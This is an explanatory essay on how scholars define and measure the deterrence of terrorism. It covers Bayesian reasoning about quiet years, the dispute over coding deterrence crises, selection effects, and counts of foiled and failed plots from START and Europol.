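# Measuring whether deterrence of terrorism works, and how the concept of deterrence was stretched

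## What is deterrence, and what else can stop a terrorist attack?

Deterrence means persuading people not to do something they could do, by making them expect that the losses or the risk of failure would outweigh the gain. Strategists worked out most of the theory during the Cold War, with two nuclear-armed states in mind. Governments and scholars now also apply it to terrorism, which is the use or threat of illegal violence by people outside government to reach a political, religious or other social goal through fear. An official who says that airport screening or a missile strike deterred terrorists is claiming that it led them to decide against an attack, and such decisions are usually made in secret. Attacks also fail to happen for reasons that don't involve such a decision.

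The question became pressing after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy* (2002), President George W. Bush described deterrence as the promise of massive retaliation against nations, and said it "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's National Security Strategy of September 2002, his administration repeated the point and used it to argue for striking first. Some political scientists objected. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) divided the case against deterrence into three claims: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their cause above anything a state could threaten, and that nobody can find them. They answered that states could still deter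 many groups, and many of their supporters, from some courses of action. Neither side had a settled test. Officials reasoned from their beliefs about what terrorists are like, the scholars reasoned largely from how terrorist organizations work, and a year without an attack is consistent with both views.

### The working parts

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) calls the party doing the deterring the "defender" and the party whose behavior it wants to change the "challenger." Deterrence requires that the challenger be able to attack, perceive a threat or an obstacle, and hold back because of what it perceives. Guards whom the plotters never notice can therefore stop an attack without deterring it.

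Trager and Zagorcheva add that deterrence also requires an offer. The defender must promise, openly or by implication, that the challenger will be better off if it refrains. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, uses al-Qaeda to show why this is difficult. The United States had vowed to crush the group, so its leaders had little reason to believe that the hunt for them would end if they stopped attacking, and a threat doesn't deter people who expect the same harm either way.

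Trager and Zagorcheva explain in words how attackers decide whether to go ahead, and notation makes the comparison easier to follow. If B is the value the attackers place on a successful attack, p is their estimate of its chance of success, and C is the harm they expect from detection and punishment, they hold back when C is greater than p × B. For example, if B is 100 in arbitrary units, p is one half and C is 30, the attack is worth 50 to them and they go ahead. If C rises to 60, they hold back. They also hold back if C stays at 30 but p falls to one fifth, because the attack is then worth only 20. If B is 1,000, neither change is enough to stop them, which is the pessimists' point about fanatics. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that p is lower at the start of a long plot than on the last morning, so a smaller risk can deter people at the start. Someone willing to die in an attack that is sure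 to succeed may be unwilling to begin one that will probably fail.

Deterrence by punishment raises C through the threat of retaliation, while deterrence by denial lowers p or the gain from success. The strategist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in 1961, and it remains standard. Defense Priorities (2025), a US foreign-policy think tank, gives sanctions and retaliatory airstrikes as examples of the threats behind punishment, and the demonstrated ability to mount a successful defense as the basis of denial. President Jacques Chirac threatened punishment in January 2006 when he warned that France was prepared to carry out a nuclear strike on any country that sponsored a terrorist attack against French interests (Fisher 2007, *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*). Reinforced cockpit doors work by denial, if they deter at all, and so does a known policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers.

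Bush's definition of deterrence at West Point covered only the punishment of nations. The White House chapter that dismissed "traditional concepts of deterrence" against terrorists also included a plan to limit the damage from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The White House reasoned that this would help deter their use by persuading enemies that they could not attain their ends, which is known as deterrence by denial. Some of the dispute that followed was about what the word "deterrence" meant.

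Theorists also distinguish types of deterrence by how close the challenger is to attacking. In *General deterrence*, Morgan (2009) defines general deterrence as a standing relationship in which at least one side would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, but never goes beyond preliminary consideration because the other side keeps forces and gives warnings to prevent an attack. According to Mallory, in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, immediate deterrence becomes necessary once an actor starts to contemplate or prepare an attack. For example, if a militant group's leaders occasionally mention bombing a foreign embassy but drop the subject because they know how that government treats groups that try, general deterrence is working. If they send someone to photograph the embassy gates, and the government hears of it and posts soldiers outside, the government is attempting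 immediate deterrence.

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an adversary do something, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to keep him from starting. Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely because the first move belongs to the other side. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the side making it usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other gives way. Israel's bombardment of Lebanon in 1996 was partly compellent. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, it drove 400,000 people north, which put pressure on the Lebanese government and through it on the armed movement Hezbollah, but rockets kept falling on northern Israel throughout. The agreement that ended the fighting was more modest and took the form of deterrence. Hezbollah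 would refrain from attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local ally would refrain from attacking Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. War broke out between the two sides in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared.

### One imagined plot, five endings

Suppose four people plan to bomb the ticket hall of a city's central station on a Friday in March. One leads the group, one can build the bomb, one has the money, and one will carry the bomb in. That Friday, no attack happens.

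In January the leader had walked through the station and noticed guards searching bags at every entrance. He thought the carrier would never reach the ticket hall, so he called off the plan. The four still hate the government and have a working bomb. This is deterrence by denial. If he had called it off because he expected the government to retaliate by destroying the movement's camps abroad, it would have been deterrence by punishment.

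Suppose instead that nobody in the cell thinks about the guards. The four would have gone ahead, but a suspicious neighbor calls the police, who arrest them all in February. This is disruption, which means stopping a plot already under way, whatever the plotters would have chosen. Mallory separates preventive and preemptive force from coercion and calls it control. Control restricts an adversary's options, and once he has none left, the defender no longer needs to judge what he is planning. Schelling makes the same distinction in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he says that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as armies, whereas a threat works only on someone with something to lose.

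The bomb-builder may have gone to prison the year before, died in an air strike, or overrated his own skill. The other three are eager and unafraid, but the bomb in the garage does not work. This is incapacity, a lack of the people, skill, money or materials needed to attack. When a government causes it by imprisoning, injuring or killing people, it is called incapacitation. If the builder was merely incompetent, the failure should not be credited to any policy.

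Changed intent covers people who no longer want to attack for reasons other than a threat or an expected failure. Suppose the carrier falls out with the leader, the man with the money decides that killing commuters is wrong, and by March nobody wants to carry out the attack. Governments may try to change intent through persuasion or economic aid, which Trager and Zagorcheva list as strategies separate from deterrence, or it may change without anyone trying to change it.

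In the remaining version, as in the first, the leader sees the guards and gives up on the station, but the cell then drives to a shopping street forty miles away and sets off the bomb there. This is displacement, a shift of attacks to another target, method, place or time after one option becomes harder. The station manager can report a success, but whether the government can depends on how many people the bomb killed in the street compared with how many it would have killed in the ticket hall.

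Defenses appear to have displaced some terrorist attacks to other targets or methods. Trager and Zagorcheva cite analysts who thought that al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American posts in the Middle East were better protected. They argue that this doesn't make defenses futile, because terrorists would have more reason to attack if they could easily reach the more valuable targets. Wilner describes how methods of attacking planes changed. After the hijackings of 2001, airports kept box cutters off planes. That December, a passenger tried to set off a bomb in his shoe, and in 2006 plotters planned to carry liquid explosives on board in drink containers. Terrorists may also delay an attack. Trager and Zagorcheva use the term "temporary deterrence" for cases where a group holds off while it builds the means for a larger strike, and they warn that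 the lull may make a state complacent.

A measure meant to reduce attacks can also increase them, an effect called backlash. For example, the police might respond to a rumor about the station by rounding up the young men of one district, and two of them might later join a cell. Fisher points out that terrorists often try to provoke retaliation, because the civilian deaths it causes win them support. Threatening retaliation is unlikely to deter a group that wants it.

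### Where the borders blur

One event can belong to several of these categories, depending on whose behavior is in question. The February arrests disrupt the station plot, and prison incapacitates the four by keeping them from carrying out another. A second cell across town reads about the trial and gives up its own plan. The arrests deterred that cell, by punishment if its members fear prison and by denial if they conclude that the police find every plot. Schelling noticed that jail both confines and threatens, and that success at confining is measured by how many criminals are behind bars, while success at threatening is measured by how few people the authorities have to lock up. A rising count of terrorism arrests could therefore indicate that confinement is working or that deterrence is failing.

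Criminologists call the effect on the second cell "general deterrence", a term that strategists use differently. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler 2024) explains that in criminology, specific deterrence concerns the person who anticipates or undergoes the sanction, and general deterrence concerns those who see or hear what happened to somebody else. Morgan uses "general deterrence" to mean a standing condition between two opponents. From here on, "general deterrence" has Morgan's meaning, and "the effect of a punishment on onlookers" refers to the criminologists' idea.

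Walls raise a similar difficulty. A concrete barrier in front of an embassy stops a truck that drives into it, and may also deter another attacker from setting out. Snyder called the first effect defense, which reduces harm once deterrence has failed, and only the second deterrence by denial. Wilner accepts the distinction but thinks the difference is very small in counterterrorism. Because the same barrier can have both effects, examining it will not show which one it had.

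Concessions can be hard to classify as either deterrence or a change in intent. Releasing prisoners may soften a group's grievances, but once they are free, the release gives the government no further leverage over the group. Trager and Zagorcheva count a concession as part of deterrence if the government can withdraw it when attacks resume, because the group then has something to lose.

Killing terrorists is the hardest case to classify. Sin observes that a single drone strike might serve to weaken a group, warn it off a certain kind of target, push it toward giving up terrorism, or warn other groups. Killing a bomb-maker might lead his organization to switch from bombs to guns, which is displacement. Killing a hard-line leader might leave colleagues who are more willing to consider a different strategy. Sin insists that eliminating terrorists is not in itself deterrence, and asks defenders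 to decide beforehand whether they want to deter terrorism as a tactic (a particular method or target) or as a strategy (the use of terrorism at all). This is sound advice for planners, but it is less useful for establishing afterwards what happened, because the defender's purpose may be clear while the challenger's reason for holding back remains unknown.

### What depends on the answer

The most obvious reason to distinguish these outcomes is money. A ministry deciding whether to put guards in every station needs to know what effect they have. If the guards deter attacks, they may be worth the money even in a year when they catch nobody. If they displace attacks, the ministry has paid for other people to be attacked instead, and if the plotters had lost interest anyway, the spending prevented nothing.

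Whether a state believes terrorists can be deterred also affects its use of force. Bush argued for preemption partly on the premise that threats would not hold terrorists back. But a belief in deterrence can justify aggressive action too. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state with this belief has reason to hunt down the financiers of an attack, even when the diplomatic damage outweighs the benefit of catching those particular people, because future financiers will take note. The same belief calls for leaving a group alone when it complies.

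Deterrence also raises the question of what a state may threaten, and whom. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study for the research organization RAND, wanted the United States to put at risk what terrorists value while preserving due process and using force discriminately. Fisher doubts that it can do both. He thinks threats strong enough to work would include overthrowing governments, nuclear retaliation and killing terrorists' relatives, and he concludes that American values are what really prevents deterrence. His argument depends heavily on punishment, because he dismisses most obstacles as no real attempt to change what terrorists decide. Denial requires nothing so brutal, but it also restricts liberty, since the guards at the station search every passenger's bag.

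## Why does an attack that never came not show that deterrence worked?

Suppose the guards have searched bags at the station for a year, and nobody has attacked it. The minister who pays them says they have deterred terrorists. He may be right, but there would also have been no attack if plotters had been arrested, built a faulty bomb or lost interest. Nor would there have been one if nobody had ever thought of bombing the station, which must be true of most stations in most years.

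To learn whether the guards deterred an attack, he would need to compare what happened that year with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the guards, which nobody can observe. Other stations are a poor substitute because a sensible ministry sends guards where it expects trouble, so guarded stations may suffer more attacks than unguarded ones even if the guards deter many people. Earlier years at the same station are not much better, because the movement he fears may have grown, split or made peace in the meantime.

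He could also try to find out what potential attackers were thinking, but people who plan attacks hide their plans, and people who have dropped a plan have little reason to confess. In *Dancing in the Dark*, a study of how analysts assess deterrence between states, Sweijs and Bertolini (2023) compare the difficulty to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence helps to solve the crime. They point out that a dog may keep quiet because no intruder came, or because it is asleep or busy with a bone. Holmes could draw a conclusion only because he knew how that dog behaved when a stranger came near. Anyone who infers deterrence from a year without attacks likewise needs an estimate of how likely an attack was in the first place.

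### What a quiet year is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to calculate how much depends on that estimate. Say the minister's adviser starts out undecided. She gives a 50 percent chance to the hypothesis that the guards deter attacks and 50 percent to the hypothesis that they make no difference. If they do deter, she thinks a year without an attack has a probability of 95 percent. In a peaceful country it might have a probability of 90 percent even if the guards make no difference. After a quiet year, her belief that they deter should be

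(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

If 100 such cities have guards who deter attacks and another 100 have guards who make no difference, then after a year 95 cities in the first group and 90 in the second have had no attack. Barely more than half of the 185 cities without an attack have guards who deter anyone.

If the station were instead in a country in the middle of a bombing campaign, it might have only a 20 percent chance of getting through the year without effective guards. The same quiet year would then raise the adviser's belief that the guards are effective from 50 percent to about 83 percent (0.475 ÷ 0.575). The guards and the quiet year are the same in both countries. The results differ only because she changed her estimate of how likely a quiet year was without effective guards, and she had to get that estimate from somewhere other than the quiet year itself.

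Rare events are therefore a bad basis for judging a policy, even a very good one. In the peaceful country, effective guards halve the yearly risk from 10 percent to 5, but a single year provides almost no evidence of this. If the adviser repeats the calculation annually and treats the years as independent, ten quiet years in a row raise her confidence that the guards are effective to 63 percent, and she would need 55 to reach 95 percent. An attack in the first year would change her confidence more than a quiet year does, lowering it to 33 percent, but it would not prove the guards useless, because effective guards still leave some risk. Over twenty years she should expect one attack with effective guards and two with useless ones, but there is a 39 percent chance of one attack or none even if the guards are useless.

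One quiet year in the peaceful country also leaves people about as far apart as they started. A skeptic who gave the guards a 10 percent chance of deterring anyone moves to 10.5 percent, and a believer who gave them 90 percent moves to 90.5 percent.

So far the adviser has considered only two hypotheses, but real cases have more. A police campaign against the bombers might deter them, imprison them, or do nothing, and she gives each possibility a one-third chance. She expects a quiet year with 95 percent probability if the campaign deters or imprisons the bombers, and 20 percent if it does nothing. After a quiet year, the probabilities of deterrence and imprisonment each rise to about 45 percent, and the probability that the campaign did nothing falls to about 10 percent. She now has good reason to think the campaign worked, but no reason to think it worked by deterrence rather than imprisonment.

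### Sixty-seven crises, coded twice

Scholars of war ran into this difficulty before most terrorism researchers did. In 1984 the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett published a list of international crises since 1900 to test what makes deterrence work, and in 1988 they published a revised list of 58. They studied extended immediate deterrence, where "extended" means that the defender is protecting another country. A crisis qualified if one state made an observable threat and the protector made an observable counterthreat. They coded deterrence as a failure if the challenger used force that killed more than about 200 people or won large concessions by threatening force. By that standard, deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 crises, or 59 percent.

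Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, recoded every case themselves and asked their students to do the same independently. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they examined 67 cases from the two lists and accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at extended immediate deterrence, of which at most two had succeeded. Even those two were doubtful. Egypt deterred an Israeli attack on Syria in May 1967, but only for about a week. The United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, but it did so by threatening to suspend economic aid, and the original lists covered military threats.

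Lebow and Stein threw out most of the other cases because they found too little evidence that the challenger had seriously intended to attack or the defender to fight. In their view, Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. The original lists had relied on what governments visibly did, such as moving troops and issuing warnings. Lebow and Stein objected that armies deploy for many reasons, and that only other historical evidence could establish what leaders intended.

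Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that they had read the sources and stood by their coding. Their critics saw only diplomatic pressure from Moscow in the Turkish crisis of 1946, but Huth and Russett cited British intelligence reports on Soviet troop movements that March. They did not deny that intentions mattered, and had dropped some cases from the 1984 list after learning that the supposed attacker never meant to attack. But they asked how anyone could be so sure of intentions in the number of crises for which documents are not available. They also wanted coding rules that did not depend on knowing the outcome. This is fair, because a historian who knows that no attack came may find it easier to conclude that nobody planned one, and will then remove deterrence successes from the list more readily than failures.

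Some of the disagreements were mostly about how to classify a case, rather than about missing documents. In 1970 Syrian forces intervened in Jordan, and Israel and the United States threatened to respond. Huth and Russett counted this as a success for deterrence because the Syrian intervention killed fewer people than their threshold for a failure. Lebow and Stein called it compellence because Syria had already attacked and then had to be made to stop. They also pointed out that the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 was a success on the original list, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke had earlier scored it as a failure of American deterrence.

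Fearon observes that all four authors accepted the same basic definition of deterrence. They disagreed about whether the challenger would have attacked if the defender had made no threat. In a footnote, Lebow and Stein set such counterfactual arguments aside as beyond the scope of their article, yet their main reason for discarding cases was that no attack had been coming. Both camps were studying named governments, with archives for at least some of them and decades of hindsight, but one put the success rate at 59 percent and the other at 20 percent or less.

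Later work did not settle the matter. *Practicing Coercion*, a reanalysis that asks which conditions were necessary or sufficient for each outcome, concludes that the critics' data support the core hypotheses of deterrence theory better than the data compiled by the theory's defenders. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new list of cases from 1895 to 1985 and adds a third outcome, compromise, between success and failure. This helps classify cases like the Munich crisis of 1938, when the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia, but he received part of the country anyway.

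### Why the threats that get tested tend to fail

Fearon argued that both camps had misunderstood what a list of crises contains. A government decides whether to start a crisis partly by guessing whether the defender will fight. Its leaders will suffer politically at home if they make a threat and then back down, so a government that only hopes for an easy gain avoids crises in which it expects resistance. A government that expects resistance and starts a crisis anyway probably wants the prize badly enough to risk a war. By the time the defender issues its warning, the governments most likely to heed it have already stayed away.

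This is a selection effect, which occurs when the factors that determine which cases arise also influence how they turn out. In a hypothetical example, two borders each have 100 potential challengers, 90 opportunistic and 10 determined. Everyone expects the northern defender to fight, so the opportunists stay home. The 10 determined challengers each start a crisis, the defender's warning turns one back, and nine attack. Nobody expects much from the southern defender, so all 100 start crises. When the defender unexpectedly mobilizes, 60 back down and 40 attack. A scholar who studied only the crises would find that warnings succeeded 60 percent of the time in the south and 10 percent in the north, although the north suffered less than a quarter as many attacks.

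Fearon found something like this pattern in two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, after German diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and come to expect no American resistance. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration, although there was little reason to think Roosevelt would go to war over the matter. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria against Serbia while privately estimating about an even chance that Russia would intervene. Russia's mobilization convinced Berlin that Russia would fight but did not stop the war, because the Germans had accepted that risk at the start.

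Lebow and Stein had discarded crises in which the threats were not very credible, which left the ones in which a warning was most likely to fail. Their low success rate is what one would expect if governments choose their quarrels sensibly, so it does not show that threats seldom deter. Fearon had tested the idea on the list of 58 in a 1994 article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. As he predicted, warnings failed more often where the defender was allied with the threatened country or lay near it, both signs that it would fight. Trade did not fit the prediction, since defenders that traded closely with the threatened country were more likely to fight but also more likely to deter. He describes his evidence from the 1914 crisis as supportive rather than decisive, partly because it rests on a guess about what an earlier British warning would have achieved.

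The same selection effect applies to terrorists. People who have seen the guards and still walk into the station with a bomb are the ones guards deter least. An investigator who studies only them will find that the guards nearly always failed to deter, however many others turned back at the door or never set out. An attack proves that the guards did not deter that group, but like a year without attacks, it does not show how many groups they did deter.

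### What an assessor would have to establish

Sweijs and Bertolini wrote after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Western governments were again relying on deterrence and had few ways to tell whether it was working. They describe seven common faults in assessments of deterrence and propose a remedy for each.

Many assessments go wrong from the start because nobody has specified the behavior the defender wants to prevent. If NATO's aim was to keep Russia from invading Ukraine, it failed, but if its aim was to keep the war inside Ukraine, it had succeeded by the time they wrote. They ask assessors to name the act first and, when a policy has several aims, to define success and failure separately for each instead of giving a single verdict. Because attackers may shift to other targets (displacement), "fewer bombs in stations" and "fewer bombs anywhere" would need separate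 verdicts.

Another mistake is to measure whatever is easiest to see. Sweijs and Bertolini argue that a good indicator is closely tied to what it stands for, and that several indicators together are better than one. American intelligence officers correctly read the Russian buildup around Ukraine as preparation for an attack because medical supplies and other support had arrived along with the combat units. In counterterrorism, the number of bags searched is easy to count, but it reflects how busy the guards are and doesn't show whether anyone stayed away.

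Assessors also tend to assume that their own side is the defender. Each party to a conflict usually believes that the other started it, and may mistake the other's deterrent measures for aggression. Sweijs and Bertolini recommend looking at the exchange from both sides, which for counterterrorism would mean watching for backlash. They also recommend combining statistical studies of many cases with close studies of a few, rather than relying on either alone. Statistical studies detect failures more easily than successes, because failures leave evidence of violence, and they group together events with different causes. Close studies can trace how a decision came about but do not show how common that process is.

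Researchers often treat the adversary as a single rational actor and overlook the fears, misperceptions and office rivalries of the people who make its decisions. Sweijs and Bertolini want researchers to ask when and how a threat entered those people's thinking, and to use psychological and bureaucratic explanations of decisions as well as rational ones. Terrorist groups have the same internal complications, since a leader may dismiss a risk that frightens the group's financier.

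The seventh fault, which they illustrate with the dog, is crediting deterrence whenever nothing happens. To avoid it, the assessor must first make a plausible case that the adversary had the motive, means and opportunity to attack, and held back after the defender tried to deter it. In their example, China had not invaded Taiwan, and the United States was signaling more and more clearly that it would help defend the island. But analysts disagreed about whether China currently wanted to invade, some doubted that it could yet manage such a complex operation, and its leaders may have been too busy with problems at home.

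The assessor only then turns to the counterfactual and argues that the attack would have come without the deterrent effort. Nobody can rerun history, so Sweijs and Bertolini settle for a probable explanation and borrow rules from Lebow to limit speculation. The imagined change should be plausible and fit the rest of the historical record. For example, the assessor could suppose that the ministry cut its budget and posted no guards, but not that the country had no police. The assessor should avoid treating a long, detailed story as more probable than any one of its steps, and should consider whether some other event would have produced the same outcome. If the cell's bomb-builder was about to emigrate, the station might have been safe without guards.

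This check would quickly rule out many official claims. If the minister cannot point to any group that wanted to bomb the station and could have done so, he has no grounds for saying that his guards deterred one. But the check can also miss real successes, a problem that Sweijs and Bertolini don't discuss. A group that is deterred early never recruits a bomb-builder or buys explosives, so it lacks the means because deterrence worked. If the assessor insists on a working bomb, she is left with the late-stage plots of determined people, and Fearon's argument suggests that deterrence would fail to stop those.

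### Why terrorism is harder to judge than war

The scholars who argued over the 58 crises knew which governments to investigate. A historian can search the German archives for evidence of whether Germany intended to attack France in 1911. But nobody has a list of the people who might form a terrorist cell next year. When a city goes a year without an attack, there may be no group to investigate, and the people whom the guards discouraged may never have thought of themselves as plotters.

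States also find it hard to prepare for war in secret. They call up reserves and move fuel and field hospitals, and even then scholars disagree about what they intended. The cell in the imagined plot needed only four people and a garage. An outsider could not have told whether they were building the bomb or had given up, so the behavioral evidence that Huth and Russett relied on is mostly missing for terrorism.

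Serious attacks are rare in most countries and tend to come in clusters, so an analyst who compares the years before and after a new measure may be comparing two attacks with one. Alexander Spencer, a critic of attempts to measure counterterrorism's effectiveness, argued in 2006 that such irregular violence does not lend itself to general laws. Terrorist groups may also need a year or two to find a way around a new obstacle, and a study that ends before then will make the obstacle look successful.

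For a long time, few researchers studied whether counterterrorism worked. In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley reported that only seven of some 20,000 studies of terrorism contained information on the effectiveness of a counterterrorism policy. In *Dealing with uncertainty*, Van Um and Pisoiu (2015) surveyed the research published since then. They found many more evaluations, mostly about Israel, Britain and the United States, but agreement on only a few measures. They cite an estimate that the United States spent more than a trillion dollars fighting terrorism between 2001 and 2011.

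Much of the disagreement came from the choice of measure. Van Um and Pisoiu found that, to judge American drone strikes, Daniel Byman cited the roughly 3,300 militants killed, David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique counted later terrorist attacks, and Megan Smith and James Igoe Walsh examined al-Qaeda's propaganda output. Other critics used civilian deaths or recruitment by militant groups. Researchers also gave the same measure different weights. Byman treated public support for a policy as a measure of its success, while Teun van Dongen treated it as a side effect. Some authors called a policy effective without naming any measure. Of these measures, only the count of later attacks comes close to measuring deterrence, but it would fall just as far if the strikes had killed the would-be attackers rather than deterred them.

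The officials who make the claims are not neutral either. Van Um and Pisoiu note that officials have repeatedly presented the drone campaign as a success, but researchers at Stanford and New York University rejected that conclusion after interviews and a review of other data. Officials have budgets to defend. A minister also has a reason to keep useless guards, because he will be blamed for the next bomb if he removes them but will rarely have to answer for keeping them. His ministry usually holds the secret intelligence about the threat and decides how much of it to publish. If he can persuade the public that an attack was almost certain without the guards, the same quiet year adds thirty-three percentage points, rather than one, to the belief that they work.

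## What do foiled and failed plots reveal?

A minister who claims that security measures protected a station has a stronger case if he can name a group that tried to bomb it. Police sometimes provide this evidence when they arrest people who have explosives and a floor plan, and the trial establishes that somebody meant to attack and how far they had got. Researchers who used to count only attacks have therefore begun to count plots as well. Comparing the two counts can help explain why attacks rise or fall, but it can't by itself show that fear of failure or punishment deterred anyone.

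Most plots never become attacks. In *Countering Terrorism* (2017), the political scientist Martha Crenshaw and the criminologist Gary LaFree compare the attacks the public hears about to the tip of an iceberg. Plot attrition is the loss of plots between first planning and completed attack, whether the police intervene or the plot ends for some other reason.

### Where each database starts counting

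An attack begins as an idea that one person may never mention to anyone. Crenshaw and two colleagues divided what follows into five stages in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), published by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. The would-be attackers tell someone what they intend, look for weapons or other means, practice, choose a target and a method, and set out to attack. The order varies, since some choose a target before looking for a weapon.

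Crenshaw and her colleagues call a plot "foiled" if somebody intervened, such as the police, a relative or a passer-by. They call it "failed" if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. The "failed" category would therefore group plotters who gave up because they saw guards with those who made a mechanical mistake.

START also runs the Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 incidents since 1970. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) counts an incident only if the attackers were "out the door" and on their way. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies are not enough. In a talk at Stanford about their book, Crenshaw and LaFree (2017) gave the example of a man who puts on a suicide vest and leaves his hideout. He counts even if he kills nobody, but a man arrested while still building the vest does not. Failed attempts, such as a bomb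 that doesn't explode, also count. The database can't be used for recent trends because the data end in 2020, after funding ran out (START, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the word "attack" more broadly. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 3 failed and 20 were foiled. The figures come from member states, which classify cases under their own laws.

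Europol and the Global Terrorism Database can report very different numbers of attacks for the same year. *Terrorism Threat Assessment 2018–2019*, by van der Heide and Bergema, found that Europol reported 2 attacks in Germany in 2018 and the database 22. For France, Europol reported 30 and the database 13. Europol counts foiled plots, but that would raise its total, so it can't explain the German gap. That gap must come from differences over what counts as terrorism or in how the two organizations collect their data.

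### How 121 American plots ended

START's researchers identified 121 jihadist plots to use violence inside the United States between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen (12 percent) succeeded completely, meaning that the attackers carried out the violence they had planned, however many people died. Six (5 percent) failed only because of something the plotters did. Seventeen (14 percent) had mixed outcomes, such as an attack that the police cut short. By subtraction, the other 83 (69 percent) were purely foiled, meaning that they ended only because somebody intervened. Crenshaw's spoken estimate at Stanford, that probably 90 percent of terrorist efforts fail, is close to the 88 percent of these plots that fell short at least in part. *The Origins of America's Jihadists* (Jenkins 2017) separately lists 86 plots and 22 attacks since September 11, 2001.

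The authorities often knew about these plots early. START could establish the stage of discovery for 114 of them, and 61 of those were discovered while the plotters were still expressing their intention. About 36 percent of the foiled plots were stopped mainly by surveillance and another 29 percent mainly by informants. Only 42 of the 114 plots reached the final stage, so the "out the door" rule would exclude the other 72, or 63 percent.

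Disruption accounts for most of the known plots that failed. The planners went ahead despite years of publicity about surveillance and long prison sentences, until somebody stopped them. A foiled plot shows that its planners were not deterred from planning, but some might still have lost their nerve before carrying out the attack.

Bombings were also more common among foiled plots than successful ones, while armed assaults were more common among successful plots. People acting entirely alone had some success in 63 percent of their plots, compared with 21 percent for all plots. These differences would be expected if the police find plots through conversations and purchases, since a bomb usually requires more of both than a gun or a knife. A researcher who looked only at attacks might conclude that terrorists had lost interest in bombs, even though many had tried to build one.

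### What changes when researchers count plots

Attack counts are an unreliable guide to the number of plots when the share that police stop varies between countries or over time. If police everywhere always stopped half of all plots, the count would be too low, but it would still rise and fall with the number of plots.

Political scientists usually try to explain the number of terrorist attacks by testing which conditions predict it. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley studied how plots and attacks correlate and did their own analysis of jihadism in Europe. They found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks.

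Hegghammer and Ketchley found that adjusting for how capable each state's security services are does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that the same police force is better at stopping some plots than others, a difference that a single score for a country's police would hide. Petter Nesser, a Norwegian researcher who has tracked European jihadists since 2003, cited a study of this in a 2019 talk published by the University of Oslo. It found that people plotting alone went undetected in 57 percent of cases and groups in 26 percent.

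Nesser also gave figures from earlier work with Hegghammer, which compared the Global Terrorism Database with lists of plots covering at least 15 years. Average yearly attrition for jihadist plots was about 50 percent in Europe and 75 percent in the United States, which is equivalent to one foiled plot per attack in Europe and three in the United States. However, Nesser put the European ratio at roughly two foiled plots per attack, which would mean 67 percent attrition.

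His comparison of Britain and France shows how counting only attacks can mislead. Britain foiled 74 percent of its jihadist plots and France 41 percent. If each country had 100 plots, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59. Somebody who saw only the attacks might blame France's policy of assimilating immigrants, even though Britain, which took a multicultural approach, would have faced just as many plots. A researcher testing deterrence could make the same mistake by crediting Britain's lower number of attacks to fear of its laws, when the police had caught more of the plotters.

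Counting failed and foiled plots can reverse a ranking, as Europol's figures for 2025 show. Left-wing and anarchist attackers completed 11 attacks, and jihadists completed 9. With failed and foiled plots included, jihadists had 24 and left-wing and anarchist attackers had 12. Researchers have also used Europol's data in a disputed study of whether arrests and convictions deter terrorists. Counting foiled plots as attacks matters a great deal in that study.

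### Four patterns and what they favor

Suppose 20 plots come to light in one year and 10 end in attacks. The next year there are only 5 attacks. If there were again 20 plots, attrition (the share of plots that don't end in attacks) rose from 50 to 75 percent, most likely because the police stopped more of them. If there were only 10 plots, attrition stayed at 50 percent and fewer people started plots. The number of attacks is the same in both cases, but only the second gives any sign that people were holding back.

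The table sets out the four combinations. "Known plots" includes the ones that ended in attacks.

| Known plots | Attacks | Explanations the pattern favors | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Deterrence, incapacity, changed intent, or displacement to another country | Better disruption as the only cause |
| Up | Down | Disruption, or less competent plotters | Deterrence from planning |
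| Down | Up | A switch to simple attacks that police rarely detect, or weaker policing | Deterrence of attacks in general |
| Up | Up | Backlash, or a growing movement | Deterrence strong enough to offset that growth |

A fall in both plots and attacks supports deterrence more than any other pattern, but it fits incapacity and changed intent equally well. The other patterns don't rule deterrence out completely. If a war abroad triples the number of angry young men, plots may double even though fear of arrest deters some of them. If plots fall while attacks rise, security measures may have deterred people from complicated bombings and led them to commit stabbings instead.

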